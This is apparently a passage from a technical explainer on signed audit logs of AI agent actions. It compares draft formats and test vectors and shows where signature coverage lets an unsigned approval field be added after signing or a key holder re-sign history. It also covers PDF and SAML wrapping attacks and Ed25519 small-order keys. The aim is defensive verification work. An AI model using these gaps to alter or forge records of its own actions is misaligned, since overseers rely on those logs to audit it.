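Sahu's draft includes test vectors, which are sample records with known correct results that programmers can use to check their software. The signing key for all of them comes from a 32-byte secret, called a seed, in which every byte is 01. In hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte, the seed and the public key are:

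```
seed
0101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101

public key
8a88e3dd7409f195fd52db2d3cba5d72ca6709bf1d94121bf3748801b40f6f5c
```

Vector 1 is a record of a policy decision about publishing a software package. It names an agent, claude-code, and a user, alice, and its time corresponds to 23:20 UTC on 15 August 2025. The complete record is one line of 435 bytes, a JSON object without spaces. Its fields appear in this order:

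| Field | Value in the original line | Value in the signed bytes |
|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | `"01J8Z7QX9K"` | unchanged |
| `action_id` | `"kriya.gate.decision"` | unchanged |
| `params` | `{"rule_id":"npm-publish","tier":"approve","class":"publish"}` | `{"class":"publish","rule_id":"npm-publish","tier":"approve"}` |
| `success` | `true` | unchanged |
| `ts_ms` | `1755300000000` | unchanged |
| `actor` | `{"agent":"claude-code","user":"alice"}` | unchanged |
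| `public_key` | the public key above | left out |
| `signature` | the signature below | left out |

The signature, broken here into four lines, is:

```
ab6afa750440d38f72dc5601f45b1df9
18de60049b2accbb438dd909222f4275
5a534ee67e2eb1397f9d3ca6bd0bf67f
1ec078ecc60c08c92438acd2b7dc5802
```

To check the record, the verifier first rebuilds the signed bytes. It leaves out `public_key` and `signature`, puts the remaining fields in the fixed order and sorts the names inside `params`, so that `class` moves to the front. There is no `prev_hash`, because this is the first record in its log. The result is again a single line without spaces. It is 212 bytes long and begins:

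```
{"step_id":"01J8Z7QX9K","action_id":"kriya.gate.decision","params":{"class"
```

The verifier then runs Verify with the public key, these 212 bytes and the 64-byte signature, and gets "valid". A programmer can also test the signing code, because Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same key and message. Any correct program that signs these bytes with the test key will produce the signature above.

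The next record in the log contains the SHA-256 digest of the original line, all 435 bytes exactly as they stand:

```
18a2a79ac5e4dcc31172783a0f33efc1518d426c5cf0ccd24982d41c9aa3ee4c
```

If someone moved `class` to the front of `params` in the original line, the signature would still be valid, because the verifier sorts those names. But the digest would change, so the next record would no longer match.

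In vector 3, Sahu changes only "alice" to "mallory" in the first record. The rebuilt bytes are two bytes longer and don't match the old signature, so the verifier must report a signature failure at line 1. It must also report a break at line 2, because the second record still contains the digest of the original first line. The test simulates a forger who has the log but not the key. The seed for the test key is public, so anyone could sign the "mallory" version correctly, and Sahu therefore forbids using that key outside the tests.

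One program produced Sahu's vectors and another verified them. The vectors contain only English letters, whole numbers and simple punctuation, so two programs can agree on all of them and still treat an accented name or a decimal amount differently. Msebenzi tested JCS more thoroughly. An outside author wrote test cases from the specifications alone, and Msebenzi's software and an independent JCS program both produced the expected bytes and hashes for every canonicalization case. Nobody has yet shown two independently written signing programs producing identical records in Msebenzi's format.

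### When signer and verifier disagree without an attack

Farley's April 2026 revision contained two incompatible instructions. The first, in the steps for signing, was to sign the JCS bytes of the payload. The second, in a later section meant to clarify what the signature covers, was to hash those bytes with SHA-256 and sign the 32-byte digest. Ed25519 already hashes its input internally, so the extra hash produces a different signature. If the operator had followed one instruction and the company the other, every honest record would have failed verification.

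Sam Gardner reported the error, and in June Farley changed the later section to forbid the extra hash. A second contradiction remained. The later section also defined "payload" as the whole record without its signature. For a shortened record of an allowed payment, the two definitions give different bytes:

```
{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"send_payment"}
{"payload":{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"send_payment"}}
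```

Michael Msebenzi found this contradiction by writing an independent verifier and comparing its output with published bytes. According to the change log in the IETF's published source file for the August revision, a check of the software in use then showed that programs were producing two kinds of record, each matching one of the definitions. The envelope kind has the fields inside a `payload` object, while the older flat kind has them at the top level next to the signature.

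| Revision | Steps for signing | Section on what the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | JCS(payload) | SHA-256(JCS(record without signature)) |
| June 2026 | JCS(payload) | JCS(record without signature) |
| August 2026 | depends on the kind of record | envelope: JCS(payload); flat: JCS(record without signature) |

Farley now requires software to determine the kind of record before computing the signed bytes, and recommends the envelope for new software. Hashing first is still correct for an alternative type of Rekor entry, which requires Ed25519ph, a variant of Ed25519 designed to sign a digest. Ed25519ph signatures are not interchangeable with ordinary Ed25519 signatures.

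If the operator's September record failed the company's check in October, this alone would therefore not show that anyone had changed it. The company should first find out which revision the operator's software followed and run the same test vectors through both programs. If both programs give the published results and the record still fails, tampering becomes much more likely, although the record may contain something the vectors do not test.

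## Checking that no field was added after signing

A check can fail even if nobody tampered with the record, for example because two programs follow different revisions of a draft. The company's verifier may also report a valid signature in October even though someone added `approved_by` after the operator signed the record. This risk depends less on the strength of the signature algorithm than on which bytes the verifier checks and which fields the company then reads.

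### Two possibilities for an altered record

Let S(*R*) be the signed bytes that the verifier derives from a record *R*. In Msebenzi's format, for example, S removes the signature field and applies JCS to everything else. Let *Q* be the set of all byte strings that anyone has signed with the operator's private key. The company receives a record *R*′ with a signature *s*′, and its verifier finds that

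Verify(public key, S(*R*′), *s*′) = valid.

There are two possibilities:

- S(*R*′) is not in *Q*. Someone has made a valid signature over bytes that the key never signed. This would be a forgery, which Ed25519 should make infeasible for anyone without the private key.
- S(*R*′) is in *Q*. The key did sign these exact bytes, but perhaps for a different record *R* with S(*R*) = S(*R*′). The verifier does the same calculation for both records, so a signature on *R* is also valid for *R*′.

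If two different records have the same signed bytes, a longer key or a stronger hash function would not help, because the records differ only in a part that the signature does not protect.

In the payment dispute, the September record is 115 bytes in JCS form without an approver and 140 bytes with `approved_by`. If the signature covers every field, anyone who adds the approver needs a signature over the 140-byte version, which the operator never signed. But if the verifier leaves `approved_by` out of the bytes it checks, both versions produce the same 115 bytes, and the original signature is valid for both.

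### Three conditions

The company wants to know about fields, not bytes. Let V(*R*) be the values it reads from a record, such as the amount, the payee and the approver, where "absent" also counts as a value. The company can conclude that these values were in the record at signing if, for every record *R* the operator may have signed,

S(*R*′) = S(*R*) implies V(*R*′) = V(*R*).

In other words, the signed bytes must determine everything the company reads. This requires three conditions:

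1. Coverage: every field the company relies on affects the signed bytes through its name and its value. Otherwise, a record with no approver and a record naming Keller can have the same signature.
2. Unambiguous encoding: records with different covered fields give different bytes. A format that joins values without separators does not meet this condition.
3. Reading only verified data: the company takes its values from the data that the verifier used to build the signed bytes. Otherwise, a second program may read something else from the same file, for instance when a field name appears twice.

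Together, the conditions are sufficient. Suppose S(*R*′) = S(*R*). Because the encoding is unambiguous, both records have the same covered fields with the same values. Coverage means every field the company relies on is either one of these fields or absent from both records. The company reads only verified data, so its accounting program receives these values. Therefore, V(*R*′) = V(*R*).

A signature must also protect against the addition of optional fields that the signer left out. In Sahu's format, the `actor` field is optional, and if the signer omits it, the signed bytes don't contain it. But `actor` is on the list of signed fields, so a verifier includes it in the bytes to be checked if it is present. If someone adds an `actor` after signing, the signature therefore fails verification.

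The encoding must also be unambiguous across everything the key signs, not only records. Suppose the operator uses the same key for a login service that signs any text a visitor sends. A visitor could submit the canonical bytes of an invented payment record, receive a signature and attach it to that record. The bytes would be in *Q* although the operator never made such a record. The operator can prevent this by using a separate key for records, or by putting a type label inside the signed bytes and never using the key to sign unlabelled text. Msebenzi's operators can sign checkpoints, which contain the number of records in a chain, in the same way as records, but each checkpoint has a signed `type` field with the value `"checkpoint"`.

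If a record has several signatures, the company must check which fields each one covers. In Farley's format, another party can sign an entry in the optional `evidence` field. That signature covers the kind of evidence, its state, a reference and, if present, a date, but not `authority`, the field that names the other party. The operator could therefore replace the name in `authority` and sign the whole record, and both signatures would be valid. If the entry is supposed to come from Keller, the company should identify Keller by a public key it already has and ignore the name.

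### One added field in three formats

Suppose an employee of the operator can edit stored records but cannot use the signing key. In October the employee adds `"approved_by":"m.keller"` to the September record. Whether verification detects the addition depends on the format and on where the employee puts the field.

In Msebenzi's format, the signature covers everything, including nested objects, except the `sig` field. Wherever the employee adds the approver, the signed bytes change and the signature no longer matches. The verifier returns INVALID, or UNVERIFIABLE if it first detects that the next record's link no longer matches. Adding an approver does not change the separate hash that identifies the action, so a verifier that compared only that hash would miss the change.

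In Farley's envelope layout, the check fails if the employee adds the approver inside `payload`. But the employee could also put it beside `payload`:

```
{"payload":{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"send_payment"},
 "signature":{"alg":"EdDSA","kid":"...","sig":"..."},
 "approved_by":"m.keller"}
```

The signed bytes are still JCS(`payload`), so the signature still matches. Farley defines this layout as having exactly two top-level fields, so a verifier that enforces the definition will reject the record. But Farley's verification steps do not include counting the fields, so a programmer who follows only those steps could write a verifier that finds `payload`, checks the signature and reports success.

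Counting the top-level fields is also not enough, because the employee could put the approver inside the `signature` object, next to the algorithm (`alg`) and the key identifier (`kid`), and the record would still have two top-level fields. The signature does not cover anything in that object, and Farley tells verifiers not to treat `alg` or `kid` as attested content. Changing either one makes the check fail, but adding a field beside them does not affect the result. A strict verifier should therefore reject any `signature` object that contains fields other than the three Farley defines.

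Farley's older flat layout has better coverage in this respect, because an approver added at the top level breaks the signature.

Sahu's draft requires verifiers to ignore any field outside the fixed list. If the employee adds the approver as a top-level field in the draft's first test record, the line grows from 435 to 460 bytes, but the verifier rebuilds the same 212 signed bytes. A verifier that follows the draft must therefore accept the signature.

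The link from the next record reveals the change, so the verifier will report a break at line 2, although the employee edited line 1. If the altered record is the last one, there is no next record and the change leaves no trace. The employee can get the same result by deleting all later records or by giving the company only the altered line.

Adding the approver inside `params` after signing would make verification fail, because `params` is on the list of signed fields. In Sahu's format, whether the signature covers a piece of text therefore depends on where the text appears in the record.

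| Format | Where the approver goes | Signature check | Link from the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Msebenzi | anywhere | fails | breaks |
| Farley, envelope | inside `payload` | fails | breaks, if there is a link |
| Farley, envelope | beside `payload` | passes, unless the verifier rejects a third field | breaks, if there is a link |
| Farley, envelope | inside `signature` | passes, unless the verifier rejects extra fields there | breaks, if there is a link |
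| Farley, flat | top level | fails | breaks, if there is a link |
| Sahu | inside `params` | fails | breaks |
| Sahu | top level | passes | breaks |

The table assumes that the software follows the draft, but a common programming shortcut can undo full coverage. Many programs read JSON into a fixed structure with one slot for each known field and silently drop everything else. A verifier built this way for Msebenzi's format will discard the added approver, rebuild the original bytes and report a valid signature. If the company then opens the file in another program, the company will see Keller's name in a record that passed the check.

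The published test data may not reveal this mistake. Msebenzi's bundle has six sample chains, and the single tampered one contains a changed value, not an added field. Sahu's tampering test also changes a value. The only tampered item in the minimum test data Farley lists is a proof used to reveal one hidden field. A verifier that drops unknown fields could pass all these tests. Programmers should take a valid record, add an unknown field at each level in turn, and compare the results with the table.

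### Why leave any field uncovered?

Sahu leaves unknown fields unsigned so that operators can extend the format without breaking verifiers already in use. A company might attach a case number to a record, for example, or the name of the system that delivered it. It could also add a second signature made with a different algorithm. Older verifiers ignore that signature and still check the Ed25519 one. Sahu states that operators cannot use this method to add a field that needs protection.

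Msebenzi, by contrast, requires the signature to cover every field that contributes to a verdict, and excludes any record type that breaks this rule from the family of formats. The rule is meant to let an outsider recompute the verdict without trusting the operator's software. The signature also covers informational fields. For example, the optional `iss` field names the issuer and has no role in identifying the key, but nobody can rewrite it after signing.

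Full coverage allows a signer to add new kinds of fields before signing, but prevents anyone else from adding a field later. JCS includes every field, whether or not the software recognises its name, so an old verifier can check a record with new fields. Farley relies on this for the `evidence` field, which a verifier may ignore when interpreting the record but must include when checking the signature.

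Sahu's rule is therefore useful mainly for notes that other parties attach after signing, and for old verifiers that have only the fixed list. Those notes can be kept outside the record. For example, the company can store the case number in its own database next to the record's digest. There is a better reason to make an exception for the second signature, since a signature cannot cover itself. A format could reserve a field for it and reject all other unsigned fields.

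For an approval, the risk of an unsigned field clearly outweighs its convenience. A reader who sees `approved_by` in a file and "signature valid" on the screen will probably assume that the signature covers the approval. Software for Sahu's format can reduce this risk by returning only the seven signed fields after a successful check, or by displaying any other fields under a heading such as "unsigned notes".

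In a sample run that Farley prints, the verifier reports a valid signature, then the issuer, the decision with the tool's name, and the time. An accountant looking for the approver would have to open the file, where signed and unsigned fields look the same.

### A field produced at verification time

For a time, Farley's own draft included an optional signed field, `verifier_sigil`, that nobody could have filled in properly, because the verifier was to produce its value during verification, after the issuer had signed the payload. The June 2026 revision added the field. Farley described the value then as eight hexadecimal characters that identified the software used to check the record, meant to show later readers that a known, unmodified verifier had done the check.

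By that time the issuer has already signed the payload. There are three ways a program could try to handle the field, and none of them works:

- The verifier adds the field to the payload. The signed bytes change, and the next person to check the record gets an invalid signature.
- The issuer fills in the field before signing. The signature remains valid, but the value is only a prediction about who will check the record.
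- Every verifier removes the field before rebuilding the signed bytes. The signature remains valid, but anyone can now write any value in the field.

Even in an unsigned field, the eight characters would prove little. They are the same in every record the genuine verifier checks, so a modified verifier could copy them.

According to the change log of the August revision, Farley removed the field because the issuer signs the payload before any verifier sees it. A new section of the draft makes the more general point that nothing a verifier learns or computes later can be added to the record without invalidating the signature. Farley now forbids verifiers to add fields to a record they have checked, and tells readers not to treat any field in it as evidence about who checked it.

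The information can go into a separate verification report instead. The report contains the hash of the record, and the verifier signs it with its own key. Farley does not define a format, but a report on the payment record might look like this:

```
{"record":"sha256:...","result":"valid",
 "checked_at":"2026-10-05T10:00:00Z","checked_by":"auditor-7"}
```

The auditor's signature covers all four fields, the operator's signature on the original record remains valid, and each party signs only what it knew at the time.

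The same method works for approvals. In Sahu's test data, the record of the policy decision stays unchanged, and a second record, timestamped 12 seconds later, contains the approval. Farley's `require_approval` decision is similar. It shows only that the action is on hold, and a later record gives the outcome if the action goes ahead. If Keller had approved the €4,800 after the operator signed the first record, the operator should have signed a second one. An `approved_by` field that appears in the first record after signing is suspicious even if the approval was real.

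### What happened with signed PDFs and logins

Older signed formats have had the same weaknesses, and researchers have tested them on a large scale. A signed PDF contains an entry called `ByteRange` with four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The signature covers *b* bytes starting at position *a* and *d* bytes starting at position *c*. The gap between the two ranges holds the signature, and the ranges normally cover the rest of the file as it stood at signing.

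PDF also allows software to change a document by appending content to the file. A viewer reads the file from the end, so an appended page can replace an earlier one while the signed bytes stay unchanged. The signature is still valid for the old content, even though the reader sees the new content. People use this feature legitimately to add comments or a second signature.

Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, tested whether PDF viewers detected such changes. Their attacker had a signed PDF, such as an Amazon invoice, but no trusted private key. An attack succeeded if the viewer displayed altered content with the same signature status as the original. The attacks worked against 21 of 22 desktop viewers, including Adobe Reader, and 6 of 8 online validation services. The online services do not display the document, so an attack on them succeeded if they reported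 the signature as valid.

These totals cover three kinds of attack, one of which is appending content. In another, the attackers moved some of the signed content to a different position in the file and put new content in its place. The viewer checked the original bytes but displayed the new ones. In the third, they altered the signature's own data so that the viewer could not find what it needed for the check, and some viewers then reported a valid signature instead of an error. Msebenzi has an UNVERIFIABLE verdict for this situation.

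PDF had no standard algorithm for verifying signatures, which Mladenov and colleagues give as a possible explanation for the high failure rate. Each software maker had written its own algorithm, and attackers could exploit the differences. The team proposed an algorithm and helped the makers fix the flaws.

Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, found 16 of 29 patched viewers vulnerable to a new attack. Before anyone signs the document, the attacker hides content in it, such as a second version of a contract. The signer sees only the harmless version and signs. The attacker then appends a small change that makes the hidden content visible, and the viewer still reports a valid signature.

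The attack worked because of how the makers had responded in 2019. The earlier team had recommended a warning whenever a file contained anything the signature did not cover. Mainka and colleagues explain that this conflicted with the PDF standard, which says some additions, such as a second signature, should not trigger a warning. The makers instead listed the kinds of additions they considered dangerous and allowed the rest. Some allowed additions could still change what a reader saw. For example, a form field can have an overlay that hides its real content until someone clicks it, and viewers treated a change to the overlay as harmless.

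This is a warning for anyone who uses Sahu's format. A company could program its software to accept an unsigned case number as harmless, but not an unsigned approver. But it would then have to predict how every program that reads the records will use each unsigned field, so ignoring all unsigned fields is much simpler. Records made of JSON fields are far simpler than PDF documents, so the PDF failure rates do not predict the rates for agent records.

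XML signatures failed in a related way. XML is a text format that marks up data with nested tags, and a signature in it usually refers to the element it covers by an identifier. The verifier finds that element wherever it is in the file, but the application may take its data from the usual position instead. In a signature wrapping attack, the attacker moves the signed element elsewhere and puts a false one in the usual position. The signature is still valid, but the application reads the false element.

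The best-known target of signature wrapping is SAML, an XML format that organisations use for single sign-on. A login service signs a statement such as "this user is m.keller", and other websites accept it. In *On Breaking SAML*, Somorovsky, Mayer, Schwenk and colleagues (2012) found signature wrapping flaws in 11 of the 14 SAML systems they tested. An attacker could use such a flaw to log in as someone else.

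*Sign in as anyone* (Stöckli, March 2025) disclosed two further flaws, in ruby-saml, a library that adds SAML logins to Ruby programs. The library used two XML parsers in the same check, and an attacker could write a message in which each parser found a different signature block. The library then verified the genuine signature on one block, but compared the login statement with a digest from the other block, which the attacker had written. Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation's login service could log in as any of its users. Stöckli examined only one library, so the case gives no failure rate, but it shows that wrapping and parser problems were still turning up 13 years after the tests by Somorovsky and colleagues.

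Farley's layout is less exposed to wrapping because the verifier always finds the payload by one fixed name rather than by an identifier. The nearest equivalent attack would use a record with two fields called `payload`, which strict parsing rejects. Using two parsers, however, is as dangerous in JSON as in XML.

### The key holder can sign again

So far the person altering the record has not had the signing key. The operator has it, and in October can sign a backdated record that includes `approved_by`. The new bytes are then in *Q*, because *Q* contains whatever the key holder signs. All three conditions hold, and the company correctly concludes that the field was there at signing, although the signing took place in October and not on the record's date.

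A valid signature therefore shows that nobody added the field after this signature, not that nobody added it after the payment.

The company cannot detect the delay from the signature, because the Ed25519 signature would have been the same if the operator had signed this record in September.

Later records do not stop the operator from changing an earlier one either. Each record depends on the one before it, so the operator would have to rebuild and re-sign all the later ones, but it has the key to do so. Sahu acknowledges that someone with the key can "re-sign an edited history from any point forward" and that nothing in the format detects it. At the speed Figuera measured for Sello, replacing 100,000 later records would take only about 45 seconds. Msebenzi likewise writes that a verifier can detect changes made after signing, but not dishonesty at the time of signing.

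The operator loses this freedom once the company or another independent party has the September record or its digest. An independent timestamp can also show that the September record existed by a certain time. The company should therefore ask when an independent party first received the record.

### A verifier's checklist

1. Obtain the public key from a source outside the record.
2. List the fields you rely on, and find out from the specification whether the signature covers each one. Treat the others as unsigned notes.
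3. Parse the original text strictly, and reject duplicate names and numbers that the parser would change.
4. Reject any record whose layout differs from the specification, including extra fields beside the payload or inside the signature object.
5. Check the signature, and treat a check that the software cannot complete as a failure.
6. Pass only the verified data to other programs, not the original file.
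7. Before relying on the software, add an unknown field at each level of a valid test record. Make sure that the software either rejects the record or leaves the field out of its verified output.
8. Record the result as "these fields were present when the key holder signed", and look for separate evidence of when that was.

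## The cryptographic assumptions behind the check

The argument about added fields holds only if nobody without the operator's private key can make a valid signature over bytes the key never signed. No one has proved this for Ed25519 or any other practical scheme. Cryptographers instead prove that a forger would have to solve a mathematical problem they believe is too hard, or exploit a weakness in a hash function. In December 2026, several of them publicly questioned whether the problem behind Ed25519 is as hard as previously thought.

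### Unforgeability as a game

The usual definition of a secure signature scheme is a game between an attacker and a referee. For existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA), it runs as follows:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes, one after another, and gets a valid signature on each.
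3. The attacker outputs a message *m*\* and a signature *s*\*.
4. The attacker wins if Verify(public key, *m*\*, *s*\*) = valid and it never asked for a signature on *m*\*.

*The Provable Security of Ed25519*, by Brendel, Cremers and colleagues, defines a scheme as (*t*, ε, *Q*)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most time *t* and requests at most *Q* signatures wins with a probability above ε. "Existential" means that forging a signature on any new message counts as a win, even if the message is meaningless. Step 2 is realistic for AI agents because outsiders can influence what an operator signs. For example, a supplier who sends an invoice partly determines the record of the payment. If the scheme is secure in this sense, an attacker within these limits who got the operator to sign every record except the one with `approved_by` would still have at most an ε chance of forging that one.

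Strong unforgeability (SUF-CMA) changes only step 4. The attacker also wins with a new signature on an already signed message, so only the pair (*m*\*, *s*\*) has to be new.

Showing that no field was added after signing requires only existential unforgeability. Even if someone turned the signature on the September record into a different valid signature on the same bytes, the fields would still be the ones the operator signed.

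Strong unforgeability matters when software uses the signature to identify a record. Brendel and colleagues cite an attack on the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. A recipient altered the signature on a payment before it reached the blockchain, then claimed the payment had failed. The sender looked for the original signature, did not find it and paid again. In Farley's and Sahu's formats, each link contains a digest of the previous record, including its signature. An outsider who could alter a signature without invalidating it could therefore break the chain without changing any field.

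### How Ed25519 works

Ed25519 does arithmetic with points on the curve

−*x*² + *y*² = 1 − (121665/121666)*x*²*y*²,

where all calculations are modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A formula combines any two points into a third, which mathematicians write as addition, and *nP* means the point *P* added to itself *n* times. The point *O* = (0, 1) plays the role of zero. Everyone uses the same base point *B*, and *L*, a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵², is the smallest positive number for which *LB* = *O*.

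To create a key pair, the signer hashes a random 32-byte seed with SHA-512. The first half of the result, with a few bits set to fixed values, is a secret number *s*. The second half is a secret string *p*. The public key is the point *A* = *sB*.

To sign a message *m*, the signer computes:

- *r* = H(*p* ‖ *m*)
- *R* = *rB*
- *e* = H(*R* ‖ *A* ‖ *m*)
- *S* = (*r* + *es*) mod *L*

The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*), with 32 bytes for each part. The verifier computes *e* from the message, the public key and *R*, and checks that

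8*SB* = 8*R* + 8*eA*.

An honest signature passes because *SB* = *rB* + *esB* = *R* + *eA*. The check includes the factor 8 because the curve has 8*L* points, and *B* doesn't generate all of them.

Anyone who could work out *s* from *A* could sign any record as the operator. Finding *s* is the discrete-logarithm problem, and the check relies on the assumption that nobody can solve it in a feasible amount of time. The best published general methods take about √*L*, or 2¹²⁶, steps.

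The hash function prevents a forger who doesn't know *s* from producing a valid signature by choosing *e* and *S* first and then computing *R* = *SB* − *eA*. These values would satisfy the verification equation, but *e* must also equal H(*R* ‖ *A* ‖ *m*), which depends on the *R* computed from *e*.

Brendel and colleagues treat SHA-512 in their proof as a random oracle, an ideal function that returns a random value for each new input. No real hash function is a random oracle, so the proof rules out flaws in the design of the scheme but not in SHA-512. The usual reasoning for schemes of this type is that a successful forger could be used to solve the discrete-logarithm problem. Suppose a forger produces two signatures with the same *R* but different hash values *e* and *e*′. Then

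*S* − *S*′ = (*e* − *e*′)*s* mod *L*,

and dividing by *e* − *e*′ gives the private number *s*.

A signer must never use the same *r* for two messages, because anyone who saw both signatures could compute the key by the same calculation. Ed25519 avoids this by deriving *r* from the message instead of using a random number generator.

Ed25519 dates from 2011, and browsers, servers and messaging apps had used it for years before Brendel and colleagues published the first detailed proofs of its security. They found that the original software is existentially but not strongly unforgeable. It accepts any 256-bit number as *S*, so an outsider can replace *S* with *S* + *L* and the signature stays valid. The IETF version, which Farley's draft cites, requires *S* to be smaller than *L*, which is enough to make it strongly unforgeable.

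### ECDSA

Farley also permits ES256, which is the older scheme ECDSA with a curve called P-256 and the hash function SHA-256. The private key is a number *d* and the public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a base point and *n* is the smallest positive number for which *nG* is zero. To sign, the signer hashes the message to a number *z*, chooses a secret number *k* and computes

*r* = *x*(*kG*) mod *n* and *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* mod *n*,

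where *x*(*P*) is the *x*-coordinate of *P*. The verifier checks that *x*((*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*) mod *n* = *r*.

The points *kG* and −*kG* have the same *x*-coordinate, so (*r*, *n* − *s*) is a valid signature whenever (*r*, *s*) is. Plain ECDSA is therefore not strongly unforgeable. An operator that links ES256 records in a chain should have its verifiers accept only the smaller of *s* and *n* − *s*.

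### Where a record depends on its digests

When a signed record contains a file's digest, the signature covers the digest, not the file itself. Linking the digest to a single file depends on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. If an operator could find such pairs for SHA-256, it could prepare two files, sign a record containing their shared digest, and later show whichever file suited it.

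| Digest in the record | What the operator could do with a collision |
|---|---|
| Arguments | show a €48 order after paying on a €4,800 order |
| Policy | show a strict policy after applying a lax one |
| Link to the previous record | swap that record without breaking the chain |
| Commitment to hidden fields | reveal different values to different auditors |

SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, but finding a collision takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Among *N* digests there are about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely when *N* is around 2¹²⁸. Computing that many hashes at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

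An operator that decides to cheat only in October has a harder task, because it would have to find a new order that matches the digest already in the September record. This takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

The effect of a collision between two records depends on the signature scheme. ECDSA signs the digest *z*, so an ES256 signature on one record is also valid for any other record with the same SHA-256 digest. Ed25519 in its ordinary form hashes the whole message together with *R* and *A*, so two records with the same SHA-256 digest still need separate signatures.

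Kao combines the two assumptions in one proof. The attacker in Kao's game can have any events recorded and wins by producing a valid record of an event that it never submitted. For records with *k* hashed fields,

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ *k* · Pr[collision] + Pr[forgery].

If the attacker reuses a signed set of digests for a different event, at least one field must contain a collision. If the set of digests is new, the attacker has forged a signature on it. The factor *k* arises because the proof involves guessing which field contains the collision. For a record with eight fields, this reduces security by only three bits.

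Kao infers that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions". The security game does not support a claim this strong, because its attacker never has the private key. It shows only that valid records come from the key holder, who may not be honest.

### Signatures that fit more than one record

In the unforgeability game, the referee generates the keys and signs honestly. The definition therefore doesn't cover an operator that deliberately chooses an unusual key, which can make one signature valid for several records.

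With Ed25519 this is easy. The curve has eight points *P* for which 8*P* = *O*, called small-order points. If the operator gives the company one of these as its public key *A*, then 8*eA* = *O* for every possible *e*, and the verification equation shrinks to

8*SB* = 8*R*.

The equation no longer depends on the message. The operator can pick any *S*, compute *R* = *SB* and attach the result to any record. In the simplest case, *A* = *R* = *O* and *S* = 0. In hexadecimal, the public key is then 01 followed by 62 zeros, and the signature is 01 followed by 126 zeros. A verifier that makes only the IETF checks will accept this signature for a payment with an approver, the same payment without one, or unrelated text. A person might notice so many zeros, but four of the eight points look like ordinary random keys.

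The property that rules this out is message-bound security: a signature is valid for only one message, even if a dishonest signer chose the key. Brendel and colleagues compared three versions of Ed25519:

| Version | Check on *S* | Check on *R* and *A* | Existentially unforgeable | Strongly unforgeable | Message-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | any 256-bit number | must be on the curve | yes | no | no |
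| IETF | less than *L* | must be on the curve | yes | yes | no |
| LibSodium, a popular library | less than *L* | must also have order *L* | yes | yes | yes |

Rejecting small-order keys works because, for any other key, *S*, *R* and *A* determine *e* modulo *L*. A second record matches the signature only if its hash gives the same *e* modulo *L*, and finding two records with matching values takes about 2¹²⁶ attempts.

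ECDSA has a subtler version of the problem, which Stern and colleagues described in 2002. The signer chooses two records with digests *z*₁ and *z*₂, picks a number *k*, computes *r* as usual and then sets its private key to

*d* = −(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(2*r*) mod *n*.

Signing the first record with *k* gives *s* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(2*k*), and signing the second with −*k* gives the same *s*. Since *k* and −*k* give the same *r*, the two signatures are identical. The key looks normal, so the verifier can't detect this by examining it. But the signer has to know both records before it creates the key, and anyone who later sees both can compute *d* from the formula above.

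### When this matters

A dishonest operator can sign two records of the same payment, so it hardly needs these tricks unless an independent party has stored only the signature. Suppose a witness stored the signature on the September record but not the record itself. The operator cannot substitute another record if it used an ordinary key, because the signature is valid for only one record. But with a small-order key, the operator can show any record in October, and the stored signature will appear to confirm it. The witness should store a digest of the whole record instead.

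Small-order keys also remove the protection against outsiders. Anyone can make a signature under such a key without knowing a secret, so an employee without access to the signing system could add `approved_by` and the check would still pass. The operator could also later disown any record by saying that someone else might have signed it. The company should check once for each key, before accepting it, that 8*A* is not *O*. It could do this when it writes the operator's key into the contract.

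Verifiers can also give different results for signatures crafted by a dishonest signer. *Ed25519 Deep Dive Addendum* (cendyne.dev, 2022) describes a test of a 14 × 14 grid of such signatures on many Ed25519 libraries, which accepted different subsets. An operator could exploit this to produce a record that is valid in the company's software but invalid in the arbitrator's. The contract can prevent this by specifying the checks that verifiers must perform as well as the algorithm.

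### Quantum computers and ML-DSA

A large enough quantum computer could find *s* from *A* with Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms and factors large numbers. That would break Ed25519, ECDSA and RSA, an older scheme that relies on factoring being hard. Whoever had the machine could sign any record as the operator, with any date, so old signatures would prove little without independent evidence of when they were made.

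The digests would remain secure against a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, reduces the work of finding an input for a given SHA-256 digest from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which Farley notes is still infeasible. Finding a collision already takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers, and known quantum methods offer no practical improvement. Farley concludes that policy digests, chain links and commitments can stay as they are and only the signature has to change.

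For new systems Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, one of three sizes of a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST has adopted. ML-DSA resembles Ed25519 but uses lists of numbers instead of points on a curve. The private key consists of two lists, **s**₁ and **s**₂, with small entries. The public key consists of a matrix **M** and the list **t** = **Ms**₁ + **s**₂. In outline, the signer:

1. chooses a random list **y** and computes **w** = **My**;
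2. hashes the message, the public key and the leading digits of **w** to get a challenge *c*;
3. computes **z** = **y** + *c***s**₁, and starts again if **z** could reveal something about **s**₁;
4. publishes *c* and **z**, with a few correction bits.

The verifier computes **Mz** − *c***t**, which equals **w** − *c***s**₂. Because *c***s**₂ is small, the leading digits of this result match those of **w** once the verifier applies the correction bits. The verifier can then repeat the hash and compare the output with *c*. Recovering the private key from **M** and **t** is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Shor's algorithm does not solve it.

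ML-DSA is also message-bound. The public key and the signature determine the leading digits, so a second record would verify with the same signature only if it hashed to the same *c*, which would be a collision.

The main drawback is size:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Broken by Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | yes |
| ECDSA, P-256 | 64 | 64 | yes |
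| ECDSA, P-384 | 96 | 96 | yes |
| RSA, 3072 bits | 384 | 384 | yes |
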